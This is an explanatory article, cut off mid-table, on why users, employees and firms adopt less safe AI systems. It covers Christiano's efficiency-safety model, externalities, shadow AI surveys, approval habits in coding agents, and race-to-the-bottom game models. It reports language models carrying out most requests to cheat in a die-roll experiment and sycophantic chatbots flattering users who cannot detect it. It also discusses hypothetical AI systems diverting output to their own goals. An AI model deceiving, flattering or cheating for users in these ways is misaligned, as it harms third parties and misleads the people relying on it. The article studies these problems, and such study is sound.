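# Why people adopt or subsidise unsafe AI, and how their motives undermine agreement on safety

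## What does it mean to choose an unsafe AI system?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work is on technical ways to train, test and monitor systems so that they do what people want. But a safe design only helps if people use it. When a less safe system is cheaper or more capable, a person, company or government may knowingly choose it, and researchers now study the reasons for that choice too.

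Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sorted those reasons into three groups in a short essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. The essay probably dates from the mid-2010s, though the copy on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, is undated. Christiano was a doctoral student in computing theory at Berkeley in May 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), and in February 2016 he last edited the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which is about designing "safe, efficient AI systems". His argument does not depend on how the system is built.

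### Technical and social solutions

The essay is about what Christiano calls the AI control problem, roughly the problem of making sure AI systems do what people want them to do. He divides solutions into technical and social ones. A technical solution is a way of building AI that is both efficient and safe. He argues that if engineers had one, the most serious worries would go away however badly society coordinated, because the efficient system would also be the safe one.

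A social solution is anything that keeps people from using unsafe AI systems when those are more efficient than safe ones. Christiano's examples range from mild to drastic. AI researchers might prefer to work on safe projects and share safe tools. States might agree to restrict unsafe AI, or seize the resources that it and its human sympathisers control. Or a single cautious developer might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could use a slower, safer system and still compete.

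Christiano thinks any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The efficiency gap is the advantage in cost or performance that the best unsafe system has over the best safe one. When technical work shrinks this gap, people gain less by choosing an unsafe system, so laws and norms don't need to be as strong. A well-coordinated society can handle a larger gap, but only within limits, and Christiano was far more hopeful about a gap of 10% than about a tenfold one. He concluded that most of the value lies in getting a good technical solution, which need not be perfect. He also said he was surprised by how often he met people who thought social solutions were so robust that technical quality hardly mattered.

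Later writers often call the added cost of choosing a safe AI system a safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a formal model of developers racing to build a new system, credits the term to a 2019 work by Christiano and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

### Efficiency and safety

Christiano defines an efficient system as one that is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with available technology. Efficiency is therefore relative, so an unchanged system can lose it when somebody builds a cheaper one.

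A "system" here may include people as well as machines. As AI gets cheaper, each hour a person spends checking its work makes up a larger share of the total cost, and Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system can need almost no human labour. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly said in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that keeping a human in the loop is going to get very hard and very expensive. Human review is one of the most obvious ways to make a system safer, so in this case the safer system costs more.

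A safe system applies its efforts in the way its users would want. According to Christiano, this means that if the system earns money or gains influence, the user must keep effective control over most of what it acquires.

He then proposes crude measures for both. His measure of efficiency is the ratio of a system's cost to what the most efficient alternative would cost for the same job. Read literally, this gives the best system a score of 1 and worse systems higher scores. But he goes on to describe "90% efficiency" as a good result, so he is using the inverse ratio there. This inverse, *e*, is 1 for the cheapest system and 0.5 for one that costs twice as much.

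Safety, *s*, is the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures, from 0 to 1. Because this is an average, a score of 0.8 could describe a system that reliably gives the user four-fifths of its output, or one with an 80% chance of giving the user everything and a 20% chance of giving the user nothing. A user who could not survive a total loss would prefer the first system, even though the scores are the same. Christiano notes that many futurists expect real systems to be very close to 0 or 1, but that intermediate scores still make sense for someone who does not know which kind they have.

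### A simple linear model

In Christiano's model a system's output rises in proportion to its efficiency, and the output divides between the user and whatever other goals the system is pursuing. Take as one unit the output that the cheapest system gets from a given budget. A system with efficiency *e* then produces *e* units from the same budget, and they divide like this:

- the user keeps *e* × *s*
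- the system diverts *e* × (1 − *s*)

The diverted output serves goals other than the user's. Christiano has in mind AIs with task-specific goals that are useful for the job but imperfectly match what the user wants. For example, a hypothetical warehouse management system might come out of training with the goal of keeping the shelves full. It would run the warehouse well but would also spend some of the owner's money on stock nobody will buy.

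Three systems show how the sums work. The figures are illustrative and are not Christiano's.

| System | Efficiency (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | User keeps | Diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

System A might be one in which a person reviews every important step. It costs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much as B or C for the same work. Its user is still better off than C's, because half of C's output goes elsewhere. B is the awkward case because its user loses a fifth of the output but still ends up 0.1 ahead of A's user.

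Christiano warned against relying on this model. He thought that many unsafe systems might not fit it at all, and that nobody should get too attached to conclusions that are very sensitive to it. The model could fail in at least three ways. It treats diverted output as merely lost to the user, but a system that used its 0.2 to lock the owner out of the company's accounts would do far more than 0.2 worth of damage. It also holds *s* constant, but a system might serve its user faithfully while it controls little and stop once it controls a lot. Finally, it covers a single round of output, so it leaves out what happens when resources invested in the more efficient system compound faster.

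### The comparison with an employee

Much the same model fits an older problem in economics, in which a principal (such as an employer) hands work to an agent (an employee) with different interests. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, describe why this problem is hard to avoid. The employer delegates because the employee has skills, knowledge or time that she lacks. To benefit from these, she has to leave him some discretion, which he can use to serve his own interests.

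Christiano points out that the employer can get more efficiency by passing a larger share of the gains to the employee, or by compromising and adopting values closer to his. In the model's terms, the first means accepting a lower *s* in exchange for a higher *e*, and the second means changing her mind about what counts as a loss. Both options have counterparts in the choice of an AI system.

He offered the comparison as an aid to intuition and advised against taking it too seriously. One difference is that economists usually take an employee's goals as given and ask what incentives would make him act as his employer wants, while the designer of an AI system, as Korinek and Balwit stress, has to give the system its goals. They don't think the contrast is absolute. Parents and managers also try to shape what people want, and programmers often have to work around a system they cannot fully reshape.

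Unsafe AI systems also differ from bad employees in scale. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that the bad-employee metaphor was "not that bad", and that he perhaps disagreed with some others who work on alignment about this. He was concerned about a world in which machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, so that there are something like ten bad employees for every human being. He allowed that social arrangements could still keep such systems from achieving their goals, but he thought it a really bad position for a society to be in. Another difference is that the output an AI system diverts may benefit no one, whereas what a dishonest employee steals at least goes to a person.

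### Three reasons to choose an unsafe system

If no available system is both efficient and safe, users have to trade one against the other, and Christiano gives three reasons why they may come down on the unsafe side:

- They are maximising their own returns, and accept some loss of safety as part of the bargain.
- They share the values that an efficient but unsafe system pursues, or they value the expansion of intelligence or complexity for its own sake.
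- They have made a trade with someone, or something, that shares the unsafe system's values and is willing to subsidise its use.

A person who cares only about private return needs to look at just one column of the table, the output that the user keeps. For the other two motives, the last column matters too. Under shared values, the user wants some of what the diverted output achieves, and in a subsidised trade, somebody else wants it and pays. System C, which leaves the user with 0.5, is a poor choice only if the other 0.5 is worth nothing to anyone who can influence the decision.

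### A narrow and a wide sense of "unsafe"

So far, "unsafe" has meant that a system sends part of its output somewhere its user does not want. People commonly use the word more broadly, for a system that exposes its users or others to a risk that an available alternative would avoid. A coding assistant that writes insecure software is unsafe in this broader sense, even if it has no goals of its own and diverts none of its output. A system that does exactly what its owner asks but injures strangers in the process is also unsafe in this sense.

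Korinek and Balwit make a closely related distinction between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The program uses names, addresses and schools as stand-ins for race and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system achieved the goal he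 set, so only social alignment has failed. In a second version, Mark had not foreseen the polarisation and is dismayed by it. The software and its effects are the same, but direct alignment has failed too, because he gave the system a goal narrower than what he cared about.

The narrow sense of "unsafe" concerns direct alignment, but only loosely, since Ted's program was not serving some rival end. The second Mark would complain about his system, but the first would not, and in Christiano's model the first Mark's system could score a perfect *s* = 1. A technical solution in Christiano's sense would not change that, because a system that is safe for its user will also serve a user who doesn't mind hurting other people.

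The wide sense is difficult to apply because "society" seldom has a single view of what it wants. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no method short of dictatorship can in general combine individual preferences into a complete and rational ranking for the group. They use a weaker standard, under which a system violates social alignment when it makes choices that people generally agree they would not make. Where people really disagree, this standard doesn't determine what the system should do. The size of the group also matters. A company's AI system can serve everyone with a stake in the company and still fail the country, and larger groups tend to agree on less.

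Most of the evidence from systems in use today concerns the wide sense, because outsiders can count cases of insecure code and injured bystanders much more easily than they can measure the share of a system's output that serves ends other than its user's. This evidence can show that people accept avoidable risks when they benefit from doing so. It provides support only by analogy for the claim that they would also hand over part of their own output to a system with other goals.

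### Externalities and social dilemmas

The first Mark could carry on because the harm fell mostly on other people. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. Korinek and Balwit count an effect as an externality when the people affected have not agreed to it and are not compensated. They list surveillance, manipulative selling and unfair discrimination among the harms, and note that externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than its developer. They ask that somebody weigh the harms to others against the benefits, not that every harmful externality be eliminated. For example, a firm that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies accept that.

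A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program suffers from a system someone else chose. Sometimes, however, the people who cause such an externality and the people who suffer it are the same group. This can produce a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if none did.

Systems A and B can illustrate this if we add an assumption to Christiano's model. Suppose that ten firms use A, so each keeps 0.7, and that the 0.2 each copy of B diverts does 0.2 of damage, spread evenly over all ten firms. If one firm switches to B, it has 0.8 minus its 0.02 share of the damage, or 0.78, and the other nine fall to 0.68. Each of them would also do better by switching, whatever the rest do. Once all ten have switched, each has 0.8 minus ten shares of 0.02, or 0.6. Every firm is then worse off than at the start, but if only one went back to A, it would fall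 further, to 0.52.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* describes a race with similar incentives. Each developer's performance relative to the others determines its chance of winning, while its spending on safety lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt all of them. The developer therefore gets the full benefit of its performance but only part of the benefit of its spending on safety. Krueger argues more generally that when safety means a lower risk of human extinction, it is a common good that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, so no single developer has a proper incentive to invest enough.

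## Why would a user accept a safety risk for private gain?

A user who cares only about her own return picks a less safe system when its *e* × *s* is higher than the safer system's. She therefore prefers B (0.8) to A (0.7) but rejects C (0.5).

The less efficient A is, the more diversion the user will tolerate. She would choose a system with *e* = 1 over A even if it diverted almost 30% of its output. If engineers raised A's efficiency to 0.85, she would prefer A to B. She bears the loss of the diverted output herself, so nobody needs to forbid her to use C.

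This restraint fails if she misjudges the system, because she can only go by the safety she believes it has. If she thinks C's *s* is 0.9 when it is 0.5, she will choose it. In a count of users she looks the same as somebody who chose B knowing its risk, but better information would change only her decision.

The restraint also fails when the harm falls on other people, because *e* × *s* leaves them out altogether.

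### Harm to strangers

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a short page for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that people could choose to use an AI system even if they believed it endangered humanity. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on people other than the one making the decision, so that person will take more risk than is good for everyone together. This can be true even of someone who strongly wants humanity to survive, if the system benefits them, they don't value survival vastly more than their other interests, and the disaster is either uncertain or far enough off that they can enjoy the benefits first.

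In one of Grace's examples, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that humanity is slowly losing power as resources move to systems like it. The client cares about this but won't pay thousands of dollars more to avoid adding one case, which would worsen the problem very little.

Grace puts no figure on the harm, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that one use of the AI lawyer does $1 million of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Write *g* for the client's saving, *H* for the total harm, *N* for the number of people who share it and *w* for the weight the client gives to a stranger's loss compared with their own. The client uses the AI lawyer if

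*g* > *H*/*N* + *w* × *H*

The last term very slightly overstates the harm to strangers because it includes the client's own share. The saving is $9,900. The client's share of the harm, *H*/*N*, is $0.000125, or about a hundredth of a cent. If *w* is zero, the client comes out almost $9,900 ahead by doing a hundred times that much damage to the rest of the world.

But suppose the client counts a stranger's loss at 1% of their own. Then *w* × *H* is $10,000, and the client should hire the human. Even a small concern for strangers can be enough, because there are so many of them. If one use did $100,000 of damage instead of $1 million, the client would refuse the AI lawyer only if they counted a stranger's loss at about 10% of their own or more. The client would also have to know the size of the harm, which they can't infer from the AI lawyer's price.

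Real weights may be well below 1%. Grace notes that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. She adds that people care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and that in many scenarios a disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it.

Her other example is someone working on the largest AI model to date, who can deploy it or try to call the project off. They think that models become a threat to humanity's existence at some scale, but give this one only a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling it off would badly damage their career. Humanity's future matters a great deal to them, but no more than ten times as much as that career does.

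If humanity's future is worth at most ten careers to this person, a 1% chance of losing it is worth at most a tenth of a career, so they deploy if stopping would set their career back by more than that. Someone who valued the future at a hundred careers would stop even if it meant losing their whole career. The harm looks small here because it is unlikely, though enormous, whereas in the lawyer example it looks small because a single use contributes little. It matters to the argument that the disaster may be far off, because if it could come soon, the 1% would include the person's own death, a much larger private loss than a hundredth of a cent. The example is about a developer's choice rather than a user's, and developers also have competitors to think about.

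### Harm that will happen anyway

Grace adds that the real downside of acting is even smaller if people believe that others will take the same action and cause the same harm whatever they do. In the lawyer example, if a share *r* of the harm would happen without the client, the client needs to count only (1 − *r*) of it. With *w* at 1%, an *r* of just 2% would reduce the $10,000 to $9,800, and the client would switch to the AI lawyer.

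For the lawyer, though, *r* is probably close to zero. If this client hires a human, nobody else will bring the same case to the AI lawyer in their place. A million other clients may use the AI lawyer that year, but they would have done so anyway, and this case adds to the harm from theirs. The same was true of the ten firms in the earlier example, where each firm that switched to system B did 0.2 of damage regardless of how many others had switched.

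If the AI lawyer instead had a waiting list and could take only one more case that month, a client who refused would just pass the place to the next one, and *r* would be close to one. When harm adds up use by use, the step holds only where one person's use replaces another's. Users can seldom appeal to it, because most software can serve any number of customers at once. A developer who expects a rival to release much the same product can appeal to it with more justification.

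Grace has a slightly different case in mind, in which everyone believes that dangerous systems will be used enough to destroy humanity in the long run. The harm comes all at once when total use passes some threshold, and further use adds nothing to it. Other people's use is then enough to cause the harm without any one person's, even though they wouldn't use the systems more if that person abstained.

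But that person has to be very confident about what the others will do. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between one use and a million. Each of the first million uses then has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the disaster, so its expected harm is $1 million, the same as in the lawyer example. The expected harm of another use would fall to zero only if a million other uses were certain. Even then, the extra use might make the disaster happen sooner. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, since people who think the disaster is inevitable have less reason to hold back.

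### When restraint leaves a user open to exploitation

The client who hires the human lawyer gives up $9,900, but nobody takes advantage of that decision, as somebody might in other dealings. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population of people who meet in pairs and deal with each other through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also cheat. Both can see which type the other has chosen.

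Suppose, for illustration, that two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people always cheat if they can. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, say another 3, so they cooperate if they think there is at least an even chance that the other person will too. Without AI, conditional cooperators can't recognise one another. If they make up less than half the population, everyone cheats and gets 1.

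A moral AI solves this problem, because a conditional cooperator who sees one knows that it can't cheat. But selfish people know this too, so they cheat it and take their 5. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which bring in more money become more common over time, so conditional cooperators dwindle and demand for the moral AI eventually falls to zero. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI and the exploitation stops, but other outcomes still favour the selfish. This is a theory about slow change in people's preferences, but it shows how choosing a restrained system could cost a user more than the difference in price.

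### Asking a machine to cheat

The lawyer example treats *w*, the weight on other people's losses, as a fixed trait of the client. Experiments on dishonesty suggest that *w* also depends on how people instruct a machine.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so cheating could gain them at most 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those using the program either gave it exact rules, picked a set of example reports to train it on, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

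| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program given exact rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a program given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A person who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the machine how to earn it.

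The 15% probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a participant who moved it by a single notch counted as a partial cheat. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked at the size of the false reports instead.

When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, with no clear difference between human and machine agents. In a version about tax, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, participants wanted machine agents to declare 83% of participants' income and human agents to declare 85%. The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered most.

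Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. The four language models in the study, which newer ones have since replaced, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In an additional study, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, which were safe for them but harmful to somebody else, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

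### Users who know the risk

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about known risks. In its experiment, 610 participants played an online shopping game. They could take a standard basket worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar), or share personal data with an AI system and get a personalised basket worth 35. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more. When participants were told that the chance of a leak was 30%, the AI option was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, or 6 more than the standard basket. For comparison, other participants faced a lottery with the same odds and charge instead of a leak.

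About half took the AI option in both cases, so people who knew the odds seem to have treated the leak like any other risk of losing money. The other half turned down an option that paid more on average. Christiano's *s* is also an average, so people may refuse a system with a high *s* if the result is a gamble.

Some participants learned only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the AI option would have paid 20 coins on average, the same as the standard basket. Yet only 42% chose it when the data concerned their preferences, and 34% when it concerned their age, gender and income, compared with 56% of those who faced the lottery. A provider that states a fairly high risk might therefore lose fewer users than one that gives a vague warning.

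Erlei and colleagues also let participants bid for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. Those who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, more than the 15 the label could earn them, and the others bid 13.6. This suggests that people will pay for safety, but the evidence may be weaker than it seems, because bids could range from 0 to 30 and random bids would also have averaged 15.

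What would users of real AI assistants pay? Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and asked each to choose between pairs of imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price and in how the provider handled conversations. From these choices she estimated what an average user would pay each month to avoid three practices:

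- $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations
- $6.46 to keep sponsored content out of the answers
- $2.97 to keep the provider from training its models on their conversations

For more sensitive tasks, the figures rose to $15.24 for human review and $4.35 for training. These are also the discounts at which an average user would accept each practice. A provider could get most people to accept training on their data by taking a few dollars off the monthly price. These choices were hypothetical, and users may choose differently when spending real money. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

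In both of these studies the risk fell on the user. At work, an employee can save time by using an AI tool that the employer hasn't approved, but much of the risk falls on the employer and its customers. Security firms call this shadow AI. About two-thirds of workers do it, according to *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026). *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* (Rowe) describes a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and the US for the security company BlackFog. In that survey, 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet deadlines. A third had shared research or data sets with such tools, and 27% had shared employee data such as names or pay.

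Many of these people know they are breaking a rule. In a smaller survey of 227 American workers by another security company, Neon Cyber, 48.3% admitted to knowingly breaching their employer's AI policy, and 63% said the policy was clear to them, according to IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) covers a survey by the firm TrustedTech in which nearly a third of employees said they would carry on using AI even if the rules banned it and they could face disciplinary action. In the same survey, 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of other employees.

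The exact percentages deserve little weight, because several of the companies behind these surveys sell products that address the problem, and their questions differ. Breaking a rule also isn't necessarily dangerous, since an employer may just be slow to approve a good tool. Still, the reasons people give are consistent with the private-return argument. More than half of TrustedTech's respondents said that AI saved them at least three hours a week, and those who used unapproved tools often did so because the approved ones didn't meet their needs.

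### Users who don't know the risk

Other users never weigh the risk. In Zou's survey, roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trained on their conversations. Users who did know had adopted more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. After Zou controlled for concern, the average difference was about a third of a measure. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only half that increase. Zou concludes that worried users fail to act mainly because they lack information. That may be right, but taking protective measures could also lead users to learn the policy, since they are likely to come across it when they look for privacy settings.

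Sometimes users can't easily see the risk even while they are using the system. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or to find them at fault. Those who got the flattering version became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

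In an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the model's terms, flattery raises the *s* that users perceive while lowering the *s* they actually get.

Participants rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), so they apparently couldn't tell when one was flattering them. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, thinks people know in general that chatbots flatter users, but don't realise that the flattery makes users more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

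It may be too strong to say that users prefer sycophantic AI, because each participant used only one chatbot and never had to choose between two. The non-sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations was also harsh, because the researchers had told it to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People might well like a fair-minded chatbot as much as a flattering one.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flags sycophancy, overconfidence and other problems during a conversation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots. The study was small and short, but together with Zou's survey it suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem, because information makes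 some difference to what people do but many who learn about a risk will accept it.

### Do experienced users take more risks?

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally needed users' approval for each action. Users could switch this off, which saves time but means that nobody checks a command before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used the tool fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

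People may accept the risk because they get used to it. Anthropic's researchers think experienced users have instead changed how they supervise the agent. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. In their view, new users check every step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

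The interruptions are weaker evidence than they appear that users were watching closely. When Anthropic sorted them by reason, in the largest group, 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users just wanted to do the next step themselves. Most of these interruptions may have had nothing to do with safety. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some may have trusted it more from the start.

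A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), further supports the idea that their trust is well placed. Researchers looked at about 400,000 sessions and had the company's own model rate how well each user understood the task. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Sessions by users of at least intermediate skill ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. So the people who delegate more do get better results. But users who know a task well haven't necessarily used the tool for long, and a successful session isn't necessarily a safe one, since a program can pass all its tests and still expose customers' passwords.

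The choice also depends on how much protection the approval step gave, which seems to be very little. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests. When the company replaced one request in a coding session with a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, if most people click through the requests without reading them, a user who turns them off saves time and gives up less safety than it appears.

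## Why would a company build, release or buy a less safe system?

A person who stops checking an agent's commands saves some time. A company that stops checking them throughout its business can also cut its prices, and its rivals then have to respond. Competition can therefore turn a small difference in cost between two systems into a large difference in profit for the companies that use them.

In the earlier example, a firm keeps 0.7 of a unit for each unit it spends on system A and 0.8 for each unit it spends on system B, after B diverts a fifth of its output. If the firm sells what it keeps, each unit sold costs it 1.43 with A and 1.25 with B. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, a firm using B can charge 1.35 and make a profit, while a firm using A must either sell at a loss or sell nothing. Competition therefore raises the loss from choosing the safer system from 0.1, which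 is what someone working alone would give up, to the firm's whole business.

Real customers don't all leave over a small difference in price, so the effect is usually weaker. Competition also pushes firms away from unsafe systems whose risks raise their own costs, but not from those whose risks fall on other people. C, for example, costs 2 for each unit the firm keeps, so a firm that bought it would be the one to go out of business.

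### How a race to the bottom starts

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this reasoning to the companies that build AI. All three then worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. They point out that testing and safety research cost money. Some precautions also make a product worse, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car, or mean not selling it at all, as with some kinds of facial recognition. Precautions also take time, and delay is particularly damaging if the first company to release a system gains a lasting advantage, for example by hiring scarce researchers or making it difficult for customers to switch.

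In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to pay for safety. Askell and colleagues think all three are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay in damages. Regulators need technical knowledge that they often lack, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

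A single company can start a race to the bottom by spending less on safety. If it gets ahead, its rivals' chances of winning fall, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies may end up in much the same positions as before, but all of them will be building riskier systems.

Being early is also worth a lot with medicines, yet this doesn't happen there. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for drug companies. Those companies still compete on speed, but only above a minimum level of safety that most people find acceptable.

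### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues analyse the problem as a game in which two companies each choose whether to develop their systems responsibly. The payoffs below are illustrative and go to the company choosing the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 3 | 1 |

The company's trust in its rival, *t*, is the probability it gives to the rival being careful. Being careful is worth 4*t* on average, and cutting corners is worth 3*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + 2*t*. The company does better by being careful if *t* is above 1/2.

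Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four reduce how much trust the company needs.

| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *t* rises | 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | If both are careful, each gets 5 instead of 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | A company that is careful alone gets 0.5 instead of 0 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | A company that cuts corners alone gets 2 instead of 3 | 1/3 |
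| Shared downside | If both cut corners, each gets 0.5 instead of 1 | 1/3 |

Liability for accidents works mainly through the last two, since it makes cutting corners less profitable whatever the rival does. Customers who pay extra for safe products increase the shared upside and reduce exposure. A close race strengthens the incentive to cut corners, because saving a little time can then change who wins.

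Sometimes a company does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts the other company to be safe. Let *t* be the probability that the other company is safe. If a company that cuts corners alone gets 5, cutting corners is worth 1 + 4*t* on average, which is always more than the 4*t* it would get by being safe. Both companies then cut corners and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by being safe. This is a social dilemma, and the companies can escape it only by changing the payoffs.

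Askell and colleagues present all this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to build trust than if they interacted only once. And they can cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else.

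### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to calculate exactly how likely a disaster has to be before companies slow down, although the answer depends on some strong assumptions.

Two developers race through *W* rounds of work. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first also wins a prize, *B*, worth far more than any single round. If they finish together, they split the prize. A careful developer pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a speed *k* greater than 1, so it needs only *W*/*k* rounds. With *k* = 1.5, it finishes a 90-round race in 60 rounds.

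But the unsafe developer runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that skips precautions in half the rounds runs half the risk. If others catch a developer skipping precautions in any round, it loses that round's benefit.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that race in pairs. Some are always careful, some are always unsafe, and others start out careful and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more, though they occasionally make mistakes or experiment. The simulation shows which behaviour becomes common in the long run.

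Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than the benefits and costs of each round. Those can then be ignored. Measure each developer's return as expected prize money per round, so that finishing sooner counts as a gain, and take *B*/*W* as one unit. The developer choosing a row then gets:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 1/2 | 0 |
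| **Developer is unsafe** | *k*(1 − *p*) | *k*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two careful developers tie and split the prize. A careful developer always loses to an unsafe one, which wins the whole prize *k* times as fast if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, *k* times as fast as two careful ones, but each may lose its half to disaster.

These four payoffs give two boundaries. The developers are better off if everyone is careful when 1/2 is more than *k*(1 − *p*)/2, which means

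*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

The second boundary concerns which behaviour spreads. In this kind of model, imitation favours the behaviour that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or unsafe. Careful behaviour therefore spreads when 1/2 + 0 is more than *k*(1 − *p*) + *k*(1 − *p*)/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*k*)

The boundaries divide short races into three zones.

| Zone | Probability of disaster when *k* = 1.5 | Better for the developers | What spreads |
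|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
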